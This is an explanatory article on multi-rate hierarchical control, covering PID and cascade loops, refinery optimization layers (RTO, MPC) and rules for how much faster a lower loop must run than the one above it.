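# Multi-rate hierarchical control: slow supervision of fast automated loops

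## Feedback loops, setpoints and why control is layered

Multi-rate hierarchical control runs a machine, factory or vehicle with layers of controllers that work at different speeds. A slow upper layer sets targets and limits, and a faster lower layer acts on them many times before the upper layer acts again. Refineries, aircraft and planetary rovers work this way. The arrangement is loosely similar when a person hands a task to an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in a sequence of actions) and checks on it from time to time. Engineers developed the theory on physical equipment, and its building block is the single feedback loop.

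### One loop

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the value on the dial and switches the furnace on or off. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) treat this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control. The room temperature is the controlled variable, the value on the dial is its setpoint, and the difference between the two is the error. Running the furnace is the action. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as a frost or an open window, is a disturbance.

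Skogestad (2023) defines control in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* as the active use of inputs (here, the furnace) to counteract disturbances, so that the outputs stay near their setpoints. He deliberately includes disturbances in the definition because they are usually why control is needed. If nothing disturbed the house, and somebody knew exactly how it held its heat, a timetable for the furnace would be enough.

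A Pearson textbook gives the example of such a house on a morning when it is 50°F outside. The thermostat is set to 55°F until 6 a.m., when the setpoint jumps to 65°F. The furnace heats the room to 65°F, and the temperature then cycles around that value because the switch can only turn the heat fully on or off.

Hägglund (2021), in *Automatic Control*, a set of lecture notes from Lund, goes through the remedies in order. A proportional controller makes the action proportional to the error, so that a small error gets a small correction. This usually leaves the room slightly off its setpoint: holding 65°F against the cold takes steady heat, and the controller supplies heat beyond its preset level only while some error remains. An integral term adds up past errors, and its contribution keeps changing until the error is zero. A derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, and so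 cuts the heat early when the room is warming quickly. The sum of the three is the PID controller:

u = K · (e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d · de/dt)

Here u is the action, e is the error and K is the gain, while Tᵢ and T_d set how much weight the past error and its trend get. According to Hägglund, the version without the derivative term is by far the most common controller in industry.

### Speed, delay and limits

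The closed-loop time constant is the time a controlled variable takes to move about 63% of the way to a new setpoint. The 63% comes from the simplest kind of response, in which the fraction covered after a time t is 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ is the time constant. This fraction is 0.632 at t = τ and 0.95 at t = 3τ. If a heater with smoothly variable output gives the house a time constant of 20 minutes, then after the step from 55°F to 65°F, the room is at about 61.3°F after 20 minutes and 64.5°F after an hour. The time constant is called "closed-loop" because it depends on both the house and its controller, so a different controller in the same house gives a different time constant.

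Delay is the time between an action and its first visible effect. Hägglund's example is a thick-bottomed pan, which can keep getting hotter well after the cook turns down the knob. A controller that cuts the heat only once the error reaches zero will overshoot, so, as Åström and Murray point out, a good thermostat turns the heater off a little before the room reaches its setpoint.

Most modern controllers are computers that run on a clock. At each tick, the controller takes a measurement, calculates an action and holds that action until the next tick. The interval between ticks is the sampling period. If somebody opens a window just after a tick, a digital thermostat cannot respond until the next one. A loop with a short sampling period can still be slow. The thermostat may take a reading every second and still need an hour to warm the house.

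A constraint is a limit that the system must not or cannot cross. Skogestad's workshop slides, *Part 2. Decomposition and optimal operation*, use the example of a driver who wants to reach the airport as quickly as possible, with a speed limit of 110 km/h and limited engine power. The best policy is always to drive at one of these two limits. On a flat road this is the speed limit, and on a steep enough hill it is the engine's maximum power, whatever setpoint the driver has chosen. One simple controller with a setpoint of 110 km/h handles both cases, provided its integral term stops accumulating error while the engine is at full power.

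### A loop above the loop

Skogestad explains layered control with the example of a cyclist, in the slides and on his web page *Work on plantwide control*. The rider first has to learn to balance. The controlled variable is the tilt of the bicycle, which the rider adjusts by shifting their body. Once the bicycle stays up, the rider can follow the road. The controlled variable is then the distance from the right-hand edge, and a constant setpoint, such as half a metre, is usually good enough.

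This second loop acts on the body only indirectly, by giving the balance loop a setpoint for the tilt. If the rider has drifted out to a metre from the edge, the setpoint becomes a slight lean to the right. The balance loop produces that lean and holds it against gusts and potholes, and the bicycle curves back towards the edge. (Real cyclists also steer, which this example leaves out.) The choice of road is above both loops. The rider makes it only occasionally, and it temporarily changes the position setpoint.

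Engineers call two controllers joined like this a cascade. The position loop is the outer loop, or upper layer, and the balance loop is the inner loop, or lower layer. The slides show that the upper layer still has one thing to adjust, which is now the setpoint for the tilt instead of the position of the body. The position loop must run more slowly than the balance loop, by a factor that engineers can estimate, so that the tilt can settle between corrections. Design starts with the balance loop because the bicycle must stay upright before it can follow a road.

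### Why not one controller?

In principle, a single controller could take in every measurement, weigh route, position and balance in one calculation, and move the body. Skogestad says academics often propose a "big" optimizing controller of this kind, which combines economics and stability in one cost function and needs no setpoints. He concedes that a controller which handles all variables together may always perform best in theory, but he raises practical objections. Somebody has to build and maintain a model of the whole process, with all its interactions. The single cost function must also assign a value to robustness, the margin by which a system stays stable when its model is wrong, and that value is hard to determine. And where economic decisions and stabilization happen on very different time scales, merging them gains little.

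His paper openly defends the simple controllers that industry uses, so its argument should be read with some caution, but others have also observed that nearly all large systems have layers. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) find the same pattern in power grids, the internet and bacteria, and begin with aircraft. In an aircraft, the guidance function computes a path to the destination, and the control function moves the rudder and other surfaces to keep the aircraft stable and on that path. Stabilization needs such frequent corrections that there is time only for simple formulas. Route planning looks much further ahead and takes more computation, but can run far less often. Guidance sends control only a reference trajectory, and control sends back only a tracking error. A single controller that replanned the route at every correction would have to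 finish that longer computation in the short time between corrections.

Each layer can also use its own model of the system. Matni and colleagues take a small wheeled robot that must visit a circle in the middle of a square and then go to the upper right corner. Its true state is three continuous numbers, two for position and one for heading. To decide where the robot should go next, they replace the square with a grid of 14 by 14 cells and five possible moves (up, down, left, right and stay). This upper-level model leaves out the heading, which the lower layers handle. Because the grid is coarse, the cells that represent the circle do not quite fill it, so the upper layer excludes some positions that would have counted as a visit.

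Skogestad says it is a misunderstanding to think that layers with different models will contradict each other. The lower layer follows the setpoints from above, and if its controllers have integral action, any mismatch disappears once the process reaches a steady state. A batch process, in which a plant makes one load of product and then starts again, never reaches a steady state, so he accepts that the upper layer may also need a model of the fast behaviour. For some simple processes, he would merge the layers.

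Another argument for layers rests on the quality of the parts. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied it with a simulated mountain-bike ride. Subjects used a gaming wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail that scrolled down a screen, while a motor in the wheel simulated bumps by jolting it. Some runs had only bumps, some only bends, and some both. The error in the combined runs correlated with the sum of the errors from the separate runs (coefficient 0.57), and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. This is decent support for treating bump reflexes and trail-following as separate layers, though the correlation leaves much unexplained and the test does not prove that there is no difference.

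Their model suggests why a rider benefits from two layers. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few large fibres, which are fast, or many small ones, which are slower but carry more information. In the simplest case the signalling rate R equals λ · Tₛ, where Tₛ is the signalling delay and λ stands for the resources spent on the nerve. The steering error is then

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

where T is the total delay minus any advance warning. The first term is the price of being late and the second the price of being crude. Bumps come without warning, whereas a rider can see the trail ahead. Put λ = 1, ignore all other delays and let the rider see five time steps ahead. A fast nerve with a delay of one step then gives an error of 2 on the bumps and 1 on the trail. A slow nerve with a delay of five steps gives about 5 on the bumps and only 0.03 on the trail. Vision, with a delay of around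 100 milliseconds, can afford to be slow because it has warning. On the same task, *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) puts the case against a single layer in terms of hardware: it would seem to need a combination of speed and accuracy that the nervous system does not have.

### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called the general idea behind this near-decomposability. He imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon concluded from such cases that each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and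 depends on them only in an aggregate way over a long one. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to track the slow changes. An upper layer can use coarse information for the same reason, as long as the fast differences below it have evened out by the time it acts. Simon warned that few conceivable systems have this property, although he thought it common in nature. His hierarchies describe how strongly parts affect one another and need not contain anyone in charge.

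### Two meanings of "supervisory"

Process engineers use "supervisory" for the middle automatic layer of a plant, which receives setpoints from an economic layer and sends setpoints to the simple loops below. Skogestad also applies the word to the cyclist's road-following. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people work with automation, used "supervisory control" to mean that a person intermittently instructs a computer, which closes the loop itself. From here on, "supervisory" has only Sheridan's meaning, and "predictive control layer" refers to the middle layer of a plant.

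The two usages overlap because people often occupy the slow layers. Skogestad's slides put a manager at the top of the plant hierarchy, then a process engineer, then operators working alongside software, with the valves at the bottom. A loop that acts once a second acts 300 times between decisions by an operator who intervenes every five minutes, and 86,400 times between decisions by a manager who decides once a day. What can either of them govern in a system that acts every second?

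## How a refinery divides control among three automatic layers

A crude distillation unit is usually the first large process that oil goes through in a refinery. Pumps push the crude through a furnace, which heats it to around 360°C, and into a tall column, where light components rise and heavy ones sink. Pipes along the column draw off naphtha (a raw material for petrol), kerosene and diesel, and a thick residue leaves at the bottom. Decisions about the unit range from choosing the crude, which can wait for weeks, to correcting a valve, which may be necessary every second. People make the slowest decisions, and in a refinery with the full hierarchy, three automatic layers make the rest.

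### From the plan to the valve

Planners and schedulers decide what to buy, produce and store. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2022), in *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem*, put the horizon for this work at weeks and months and note that it relies on the plant's average behaviour. The detailed schedule typically changes every few days. It specifies which tank the unit will draw from next and which products it will make. The next layer receives this schedule along with current prices.

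That next layer is real-time optimization (RTO), which computes the most profitable setpoints from a model and current data. It runs every few hours. For distillation units, according to Câmara and colleagues (2016) in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, the minimum interval between runs is typically 30 minutes to 2 hours. Its inputs are prices, measurements from the plant, and limits on equipment and product quality. In Skogestad's version, it minimizes an economic cost of the form

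J_econ = p_F · F − p_P · P + p_E · E

F is the flow of feed and P the flow of product, both in kg/s, and E is the energy use in joules per second. Each p is the matching price, per kilogram or per joule, so J_econ is in dollars per second and is negative when the plant makes money. A unit with several products has one P and one price for each. The optimizer searches for the lowest J_econ that satisfies a detailed physical model of the plant at steady state, when flows, temperatures and compositions have stopped changing. It sends the layer below the setpoints for this optimum, such as a furnace temperature or a quality target for the diesel.

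Model predictive control (MPC) receives these setpoints and recalculates roughly once a minute. Its model is simpler but includes time. It is usually a linear model that engineers have fitted to experiments in which they stepped one input and recorded what followed. At each run, MPC predicts the next N steps and chooses the input changes that minimize a tracking cost:

J_track = Σ (from k = 0 to N) [ (y_k − y_s,k)ᵀ Q (y_k − y_s,k) + Δu_kᵀ R Δu_k ]

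Here y_k lists the predicted values of the controlled variables at step k, y_s,k lists their setpoints, and Δu_k lists the changes in the inputs at that step. Q and R are tables of weights, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a weighted sum of squares. With one controlled variable and one input, the bracket is Q · (y − y_s)² + R · (Δu)². A larger Q relative to R gives tighter tracking, larger moves and less robustness. MPC applies only the first set of moves, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Prices affect this function only through the setpoints that RTO chose.

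Most of the inputs that MPC adjusts are setpoints for regulatory control loops. These loops are the PID controllers of the previous section, which hold flows, pressures, levels and temperatures and act about once a second or faster. Each uses a setpoint and a measurement to set a valve position or the setpoint of an even faster loop. They keep the plant from drifting in the short term, and engineers can tune them on the running plant without a model of the whole process.

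### One optimization cycle

Câmara and colleagues studied two commercial RTO packages from different suppliers that ran on crude distillation units in two Brazilian refineries. Both packages followed the same cycle.

The software first checks whether the plant is at steady state. One package did this with 28 signals (10 flows and 18 temperatures). A standard test, which goes back to John von Neumann, compares each signal's variance s² with the mean squared difference s_d² between successive readings. If a signal only jitters around a constant value, successive readings differ as much as any others, and the ratio s_d²/s² is near 2. If the signal drifts, successive readings differ little compared with the overall spread, so the ratio is small. The plant counts as steady when a large enough share of the signals pass.

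Next comes data reconciliation. Instruments never agree perfectly, and the measured flows out of a column rarely add up to the measured flow in. The software averages about an hour of readings and looks for values close to these averages that also satisfy the balances of mass and energy. In practice it does this in the same calculation as the parameter update, in which it adjusts uncertain quantities in the model, such as the composition of the feed, to minimize

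Σ (z̄_j − z_j)² / w_j²

where z̄_j is the average reading of instrument j, z_j is the value that the model gives for it, and w_j is the standard deviation of that instrument's readings. An accurate thermometer therefore counts for more than a poor flow meter.

The software then uses the updated model, which had about 100,000 equations in one of the refineries, to search for the most profitable operating point. It sends the new setpoints to the predictive control layer, which works out how to reach them. The next cycle can start once the minimum interval has passed and the plant is steady again.

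### A change of crude

Suppose a unit processes 200 kg/s and the operators switch to a tank of lighter crude at 10:00. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

Lighter oil absorbs more heat as it vaporizes, so the temperature at the furnace outlet falls from 360°C to 357°C within a couple of minutes. The temperature controller signals for more fuel, the fuel-flow controller opens its valve within seconds, and by 10:10 the outlet is back at 360°C. The regulatory loops make this correction without a new setpoint from the layer above.

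The column now receives less material in the diesel range. If the unit keeps drawing 50 kg/s of diesel, heavier oil will get into the diesel. A common measure of this is the 95% point, the temperature by which 95% of a sample has boiled off. At 10:06, MPC predicts that the 95% point will rise from 355°C to 364°C, past a limit of 360°C. Over the next 40 minutes, MPC lowers the diesel flow setpoint in small steps from 50 to 46 kg/s, and after each step the flow loop adjusts the valve within seconds. The 95% point peaks at 358°C and returns to 355°C.

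By 13:00 the unit has settled, and at 14:00, after an hour of steady readings, RTO runs. The parameter update indicates a lighter feed, and the optimizer calculates that the furnace is now hotter than necessary. Lowering the setpoint to 356°C would save 2 MW of heat, worth $0.02 per second at $10 per gigajoule. It would also leave another 0.04 kg/s of diesel in the residue, losing $0.01 per second if diesel sells for $0.25 per kilogram more than residue. J_econ therefore falls by $0.01 per second, or about $860 a day. RTO sends the new setpoint to MPC, which lowers the furnace temperature over half an hour while keeping the diesel within its limit, and the temperature loop follows. The planners see only the week's yields, which may change what they will pay for that crude next time.

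### The steady-state wait

Between 10:00 and 14:00, the unit in the example stayed safe and made diesel of the right quality, but it ran at yesterday's optimum. Engineers call this delay the steady-state wait. It exists because the optimizer's model doesn't represent change over time. If the software fitted such a model to a plant that was still changing, it would treat a temporary temperature as a lasting one and could compute unprofitable or even hazardous setpoints.

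The loss from waiting depends on how often conditions change. In this example, four hours at the old furnace temperature cost about $144. With a new crude once a week, the plant misses about 2% of the possible gain, and with a new crude every six hours it would miss two thirds. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) lists other changes that shift the optimum, including ageing catalysts, fouled heat exchangers and energy prices that fluctuate with the share of renewable electricity. The optimizer has plenty of time to respond when a heat exchanger fouls over months. If the feed varies every hour, however, the plant may never settle, and a steady-state optimizer then has no valid data. On a site with several units, site-wide optimization must also wait until all of them are steady at once.

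Deciding when a real plant is steady is partly a matter of judgement. Câmara and colleagues applied the standard test to eight signals over 23 days and found that it almost never classified them as steady, partly because plant computers smooth the data, which makes consecutive readings similar even when nothing is drifting. The commercial package let users set a tolerance that overrode the test. With the refinery's tolerance, the same signals were classified as steady nearly all the time. In at least one stretch of the data, readings taken while the plant was visibly unsteady went into the steady-state model.

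The same study reports rare data on industrial RTO performance. One package ran 1,000 times in three months, and the reconciliation and parameter update converged in only 59.7% of the runs. The software described the crude with 11 parameters, and its estimates often jumped by as much as 20% between runs about an hour and a half apart, although the refinery changed crude only about once a week. The parameters were evidently absorbing noise and errors from elsewhere in the model. The median run predicted a profit gain of 0.01%, and Câmara and colleagues found that the profit calculated at the start of the next run fell short of the prediction more often than not. Both profit figures cover one unit and come from the RTO's own model, not the refinery's accounts. Still, they suggest that many setpoint changes were responses to noise.

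Fitting the data better would not necessarily fix this. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (*A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, 2026) simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical, so that they knew its true optimum. They trained six variants of a neural-network model, with 20 networks each, on data from the whole region in which the optimizer would search. All six variants predicted concentrations well on data held back from training, and the 20 networks within each variant agreed closely. Five of the six were still useless for RTO. At the setpoints calculated from the worst networks, the simulated plant lost close to 30% of its profit if the model had known physics built in, and over 50% if it had none.

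The variant that worked was trained on direct measurements of reaction rates, which a real plant does not normally have. A conventional model with the right equations, fitted to about 0.25% of the data with 1% noise added, lost only 1.3%. The larger losses occurred partly because an optimizer moves to wherever the model predicts the most profit, including places where the model overestimates it. An average error of a few percent does not prevent this. The result comes from a simulation and the largest losses are worst cases, but the usual model checks gave no warning of them.

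### Optimizing without the wait

One remedy is dynamic RTO, which updates the parameters and optimizes using a model of how the plant changes over time. It can use data from a plant that hasn't settled, and it plans a whole sequence of moves towards the new optimum. Each run requires a much larger calculation.

A hybrid method that needs less computation updates the parameters continuously with a dynamic model but optimizes with a steady-state one. If the dynamic model is accurate, the state where the plant will settle can be predicted from its current parameters, so the optimizer can calculate the best steady state without waiting for the plant to settle. The method does not optimize the plant's path to that state.

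*Steady-state Real-time Optimization Using Transient Measurements on an Experimental Rig* (Matias, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) compared the three methods on a laboratory model of an offshore oil field. Three hoses represented the wells, with water for oil and air for gas. Injecting gas into a well makes the liquid lighter and helps it rise. The optimizer had to divide a limited supply of gas among the wells while valves imitated changes in the reservoir. The regulatory loops reached a new gas flow in about 4 seconds, the rig settled in about 20 seconds, and each optimizer ran every 10 seconds.

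Steady-state RTO raised profit by about 1% on average over an equal split of the gas, while dynamic RTO and the hybrid each raised it by about 1.8%. The steady-state version made its main changes only after the disturbances had stopped. The hybrid took about half as long to compute as dynamic RTO (0.11 against 0.20 seconds). Each method was run only twice on a small rig, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the setpoints from dynamic RTO and the hybrid mostly overlapped. Matias and colleagues explain that the wells responded much faster than the disturbances changed, so there was little to gain from optimizing the path between steady states.

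### One optimizer or separate layers

Economic MPC merges the layers. At each step of its horizon, it adds J_econ to a control-performance term like the one in J_track, and it minimizes the total directly over the plant's inputs.

The case for merging the layers is strongest for plants that are seldom at steady state. A batch process never is, and a plant that often switches between product grades makes or loses much of its money during the switches. Separate layers handle these periods badly because steady-state RTO can't update its targets until the plant settles, and the tracking objective penalizes a profitable deviation as heavily as an unprofitable one. An optimizer that accounts for both prices and changes over time can take advantage of the profitable deviations.

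Skogestad also has more specific objections to one big controller. One concerns a tank whose level depends on an outflow valve that nobody has modelled well. In a cascade, an engineer puts a flow meter after the valve, a fast loop holds the flow at a setpoint, and the level controller adjusts that setpoint. The fast loop corrects for the valve's behaviour without a model of it. MPC can use the flow meter only if it has a model of the valve, and it is unclear how to tune it to rely more on the meter than on the model. In practice, engineers build the flow loop first and put MPC on top. A new plant needs simple loops anyway, because it has to start up before anyone has the data for a dynamic model. Skogestad also cites N. L. Ricker's 1996 finding that separate PID controllers did better than nonlinear MPC on a standard simulated plant, even at handling constraints, which is supposed to be a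 strength of MPC.

These arguments count more against replacing the regulatory loops with MPC than against dynamic optimization above them. Skogestad prefers MPC where many variables interact strongly or where future prices and disturbances are known in advance. He would accept economic MPC where the time scales of optimization and control are too close together to separate. On the other side, James Rawlings, who has published on economic MPC, co-authored the vinyl acetate study. In it, Dake and colleagues write that steady-state RTO is preferable when disturbances vary slowly compared with the time the plant needs to settle, because it takes less computation to solve. Both sides therefore largely agree that the choice depends on how the time scales compare. A crude unit that settles in a few hours and gets new feed once a week has well-separated time scales, so merging its layers would probably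 gain little.

Ordinary controllers can also replace the optimization layer. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad review such methods under the name feedback optimizing control. Where it is best to run at a limit, a controller holds the plant there. For the inputs that remain free, a controller keeps the slope of the cost, dJ/du, at zero, or controls a measurement that stands in for the slope. This avoids both waiting for steady state and optimizing online. Dake and colleagues object that a slope of zero can mark a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point, and that estimating the slope by experiments on the plant is very slow. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies machine learning to this approach to handle disturbances too fast for steady-state RTO.

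### What plants use, and what people still do

Few plants have all three automatic layers. In April 2003, *Real-time optimization for refining*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reported about 5,000 applications of advanced process control worldwide, which includes MPC, but only 100 or so large refinery applications of RTO. Later descriptions agree with those proportions. Skogestad wrote in 2023 that MPC became common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s but has spread much more slowly to other process industries, which mostly combine simple controllers. He also says that industry usually has no optimization layer. Câmara and colleagues, however, call RTO widely used in petrochemicals, so it may be fairly common in that sector and rare elsewhere. The more advanced versions are rarer still. Matias and colleagues knew of no mature industrial use of dynamic RTO in 2021, and Skogestad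 says that practitioners rarely use economic MPC.

Matias and colleagues cite a 1983 estimate that steady-state RTO combined with advanced control could raise profit by up to 10%, but they consider the 1 to 2% gain on their rig typical of real production systems. Even 1% is a lot of money for a large refinery, but it has to pay for a detailed model and for people who can maintain it. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad report that companies often lack such people and end up switching the optimizer off. They also describe a conflict between the optimizer and the planning layer. Both optimize economics, but the planning layer does so for average conditions over months and the optimizer for current conditions, and what is best for one unit today may not suit the plan for the whole site.

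Where there is no RTO, any economic optimization above the controllers is manual. In offshore fields, for example, operators and engineers decide each day how much gas to inject into each well. Even where RTO runs, much of its behaviour depends on human choices. In the Brazilian refineries, engineers relied mostly on experience to choose the signals for the steady-state test, its tolerances, the parameters to update and the setpoints that the optimizer could change. The refineries did not usually measure the crude's properties online, so they took them from databases that could be out of date. Newer AI tools address some of this engineering work. *little m* (2026), which describes an AI agent for process optimization, cites systems that predict a control structure from a process diagram or write code for industrial controllers.

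## How much faster the lower loop must be

In a cascade, the lower loop needs time to settle between corrections from the upper loop. If a refinery's flow loop were nearly as slow as the predictive control layer that sets its target, the predictive layer would keep correcting errors that the flow loop was already removing, and the two would take turns overcorrecting.

The time-scale separation between two loops is τ₁/τ₂, where τ₁ is the closed-loop time constant of the upper loop and τ₂ is that of the lower loop. As a rule of thumb, Skogestad recommends a separation of at least 4 and preferably 10.

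### Where the 4 comes from

One argument for the rule is that the lower loop should finish responding before the upper loop does. If the lower loop has a first-order response (a simple exponential, like that of the heated house), a separation of 4 lets it move 98.2% of the way to a new setpoint within one time constant of the upper loop. Skogestad considers the lower loop settled at that point, for practical purposes.

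His other argument looks at both loops together. Suppose a controller holds the level of a storage tank by changing the setpoint of a flow loop. Let h be the level and q the net flow into the tank, in units where a flow of 1 raises the level by 1 per minute. Then

dh/dt = q

τ₂ · dq/dt = q_s − q

q_s = (h_s − h)/τ₁

where h_s and q_s are the setpoints for level and flow. If the flow always matched its setpoint at once, the level would approach h_s with a time constant of exactly τ₁. To see what the lag in the flow does, combine the three equations into one for the level and look for solutions of the form exp(s·t). The possible values of s, which engineers call the poles, solve

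τ₁ · τ₂ · s² + τ₁ · s + 1 = 0

A negative real pole means smooth decay, a pair of complex poles means oscillation, and a pole with a positive real part means growth. By the quadratic formula, the poles here are real only if τ₁/τ₂ is at least 4. The damping ratio ζ, which is below 1 when a system oscillates, is ½ · √(τ₁/τ₂). The table shows how the level responds to a sudden change in its setpoint.

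| Separation τ₁/τ₂ | Damping ratio ζ | Overshoot of the level | Progress of the flow loop within one τ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 44% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | none | 98.2% |
| 10 | 1.58 | none | over 99.99% |

The response doesn't change sharply at a separation of 4, and at 3 the overshoot is already too small to matter. This model is stable at every positive separation because the coefficients of the quadratic are all positive, so its solutions always have negative real parts. Even if the flow loop is four times slower than the level loop, the level swings for a while and then settles. In this model, following the rule of 4 therefore prevents oscillation but isn't needed for stability.

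Real loops need more separation than the model predicts, probably in large part because the model leaves out delays and smaller lags. Skogestad writes that at a separation of about 3 or less, the loops start to interact and resonate, and performance suffers even when the process behaves exactly as the engineer expected. He cites F. G. Shinskey for a minimum of 4 and two textbooks, one of them his own with Ian Postlethwaite, for a minimum of 5.

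The preference for 10 comes from uncertainty about the process. If the pressure behind a valve drops, the same valve movement changes the flow less, so the flow loop slows down. If the upper process becomes more sensitive, the upper loop speeds up. Both changes reduce the separation. If the lower process becomes half as sensitive and the upper process twice as sensitive, a separation of 10 falls to 2.5 and the tank model overshoots by about 2%, whereas a separation of 4 falls to 1 and the model overshoots by 16%.

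Power electronics also uses a factor of ten, for a related reason. Mallik (2022), in *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control*, explains that a lower loop ten times faster adds so little lag that the upper loop's designer can ignore it. In the first-order model, that lag is about 6 degrees of a 360-degree cycle at the frequency that matters for the upper loop, compared with 14 degrees at a factor of 4.

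### Where instability comes from

Delay is the most common cause of instability in a cascade. Suppose the flow loop in the tank example starts to respond 1 minute after each setpoint change, with a time constant of 1 minute. Vassnes's master's thesis, *Tuning of cascade control systems* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology, 2024), also approximates a lower loop as a delay followed by a first-order response.

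A loop becomes unstable when a swing travels all the way round it and comes back in step with itself and at least as large. Consider a swing with a frequency of ω radians per minute. The tank shifts it by a quarter of a cycle (π/2 radians), the delay by ω and the flow loop's gradual response by arctan ω. Because the controller acts against the error, the swing comes back in step when these shifts add up to half a cycle:

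ω + arctan ω = π/2

The solution is ω ≈ 0.86, or one swing every 7.3 minutes. Each trip round the loop multiplies the size of this swing by 1/(τ₁ · ω · √(1 + ω²)), which equals 1 when τ₁ is about 0.88 minutes. If the engineer sets τ₁ any lower, the swings grow until a valve reaches its limit or the tank overflows.

A τ₁ of 0.88 minutes is a separation of only 0.88, so the rule of 4 leaves a wide margin of stability here. But it no longer prevents oscillation, which with this delay disappears only at a separation of about 6.2. With a delay of 5 minutes and the same 1-minute time constant, even stability requires a τ₁ above 3.7 minutes, so the 4 minutes given by the rule would be close to the limit. The rule prevents oscillation in both cases if τ₂ includes the delay. τ₂ is then the full time the flow takes to cover 63% of a change, which is 2 minutes in the first case and 6 minutes in the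 second. Four times these figures is 8 and 24 minutes, above the 6.2 and 16.6 minutes at which the oscillation disappears.

Integral action can also destabilize a cascade, even without delay. *Sensitivity-Conditioning* (Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2021) gives an example with two loops, each with a proportional and an integral term, and all four gains equal to 1. Each loop is stable on its own, but the cascade is unstable. It becomes stable if the lower loop runs about 1.33 times faster.

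Their other example has an upper process that is unstable without the lower layer's help, like a bicycle that falls unless the rider keeps shifting their weight:

dx₁/dt = x₁ − 2x₂

ε · dx₂/dt = ½x₁ − ½x₂

Here x₁ belongs to the upper layer and x₂ to the lower layer, and a smaller ε makes the lower layer faster. If x₂ stays at zero, x₁ grows exponentially. If x₁ stays constant, x₂ settles at the same value as x₁. If x₂ did this instantly, the first equation would become dx₁/dt = −x₁, and x₁ would decay to zero with a time constant of 1.

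In reality x₂ takes time to catch up, and x₁ grows in the meantime. The poles of the full system solve

s² + (1/(2ε) − 1) · s + 1/(2ε) = 0

The system is stable only if the middle coefficient is positive, which requires ε to be below 1/2. The lower layer has a time constant of 2ε, so the separation must be above 1. At ε = 1, the lower layer is half as fast as the upper one, and deviations oscillate and double about every 2.8 units of time. Oscillation disappears only at a separation of 5.8, so some remains at the usual minimum of 4.

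### The general theorem

Singular perturbation theory covers all such cases by splitting the analysis into two checks. The first is whether the lower layer settles when the upper layer is held still. The second is whether the upper layer is stable if the lower layer is assumed to settle instantly. If both checks succeed and the equations are reasonably smooth, the whole system is stable as long as the lower layer is fast enough, meaning that ε is below some threshold ε̄. In the last example, ε̄ is 1/2.

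This result formally justifies designing each layer separately, and it applies to nonlinear systems as well as to tanks and thermostats. It guarantees that a threshold exists, but engineers must still calculate or estimate it for their own system. Skogestad points out that if ε = τ₂/τ₁, his range of 4 to 10 corresponds to ε between 0.25 and 0.1, whereas the mathematical limit is ε → 0. A separation of 4 is therefore far from the ideal case and may not be enough for an unusual process.

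The theorem also applies when the slowest part of the system is in the inner loop, provided that part is much slower than everything else. *DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Distributed Control* (2026), for example, analyses small direct-current power networks in which the slowest part is an integrator inside the inner loop.

### Measured gains and best separations

In *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control* (1956), Franks and Worley used an analog computer to compare a cascade with a single controller. They simulated seven processes, each in two parts. The part inside the lower loop always had a main lag of 10 seconds, while the main lag of the rest varied from 0 to 100 seconds, giving lag ratios from 0 to 10. For each process, they tuned both systems to minimize the integral of time multiplied by the absolute error. Finding one optimum typically took 40 to 50 runs.

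For small setpoint changes, the cascade did three to five times better on this measure, except as the lag ratio approached 0, and its advantage was greatest when the two lags were equal. For disturbances that entered inside the lower loop, the advantage was as much as 2,000 to 1 at a lag ratio of 10, because the lower loop removed nearly all of the disturbance before it reached the final output. At a ratio of 0, where the upper loop had no process of its own to control, the cascade gave no improvement for setpoint changes and did worse than a single controller for disturbances outside the lower loop. The cascade also made almost no difference at start-up, because the input was at its maximum most of the time under either system.

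Their worked example is a chemical reactor with a steam jacket. The main lag was 3.2 minutes for the jacket temperature and 10 minutes for the product temperature, a ratio of about 3. From their curves, they predicted improvements of 3.6 to 1 for setpoint changes, 7.4 to 1 for changes in the mass in the reactor, and 400 to 1 for changes in the steam supply.

These figures are a good reason to build a lower loop, but they are little help in determining the minimum separation. The lag ratios compare lags in the process, and a controller can make its loop much faster than the process inside it, so the closed loops can be further apart in speed even when the lag ratio is 1. The error measure also multiplies each error by the time since the disturbance, which heavily penalizes errors that linger, so a ratio of 2,000 to 1 does not mean that the temperature deviated 2,000 times less.

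Vassnes looked for the best separation by simulating a tank with a valve. He tuned the controllers for the expected process, tested each tuning on 36 variants with different gains and delays, and chose the τ₁ with the lowest average cost. The cost combined the size of the error with the total up-and-down movement of the signal.

If the gain of the lower process could fall to a quarter of its expected value, the best separation for the tank ranged from 5.5 to 14 across seven starting cases. If it could fall to a tenth, the range was 8 to 19. Vassnes concluded that a lower bound of 5 fits better than 4 and that his results do not support any upper bound. In every case he plotted, performance worsened sharply when τ₁ was too short but only gradually when it was too long, so a slower upper loop is the safer choice when an engineer is unsure.

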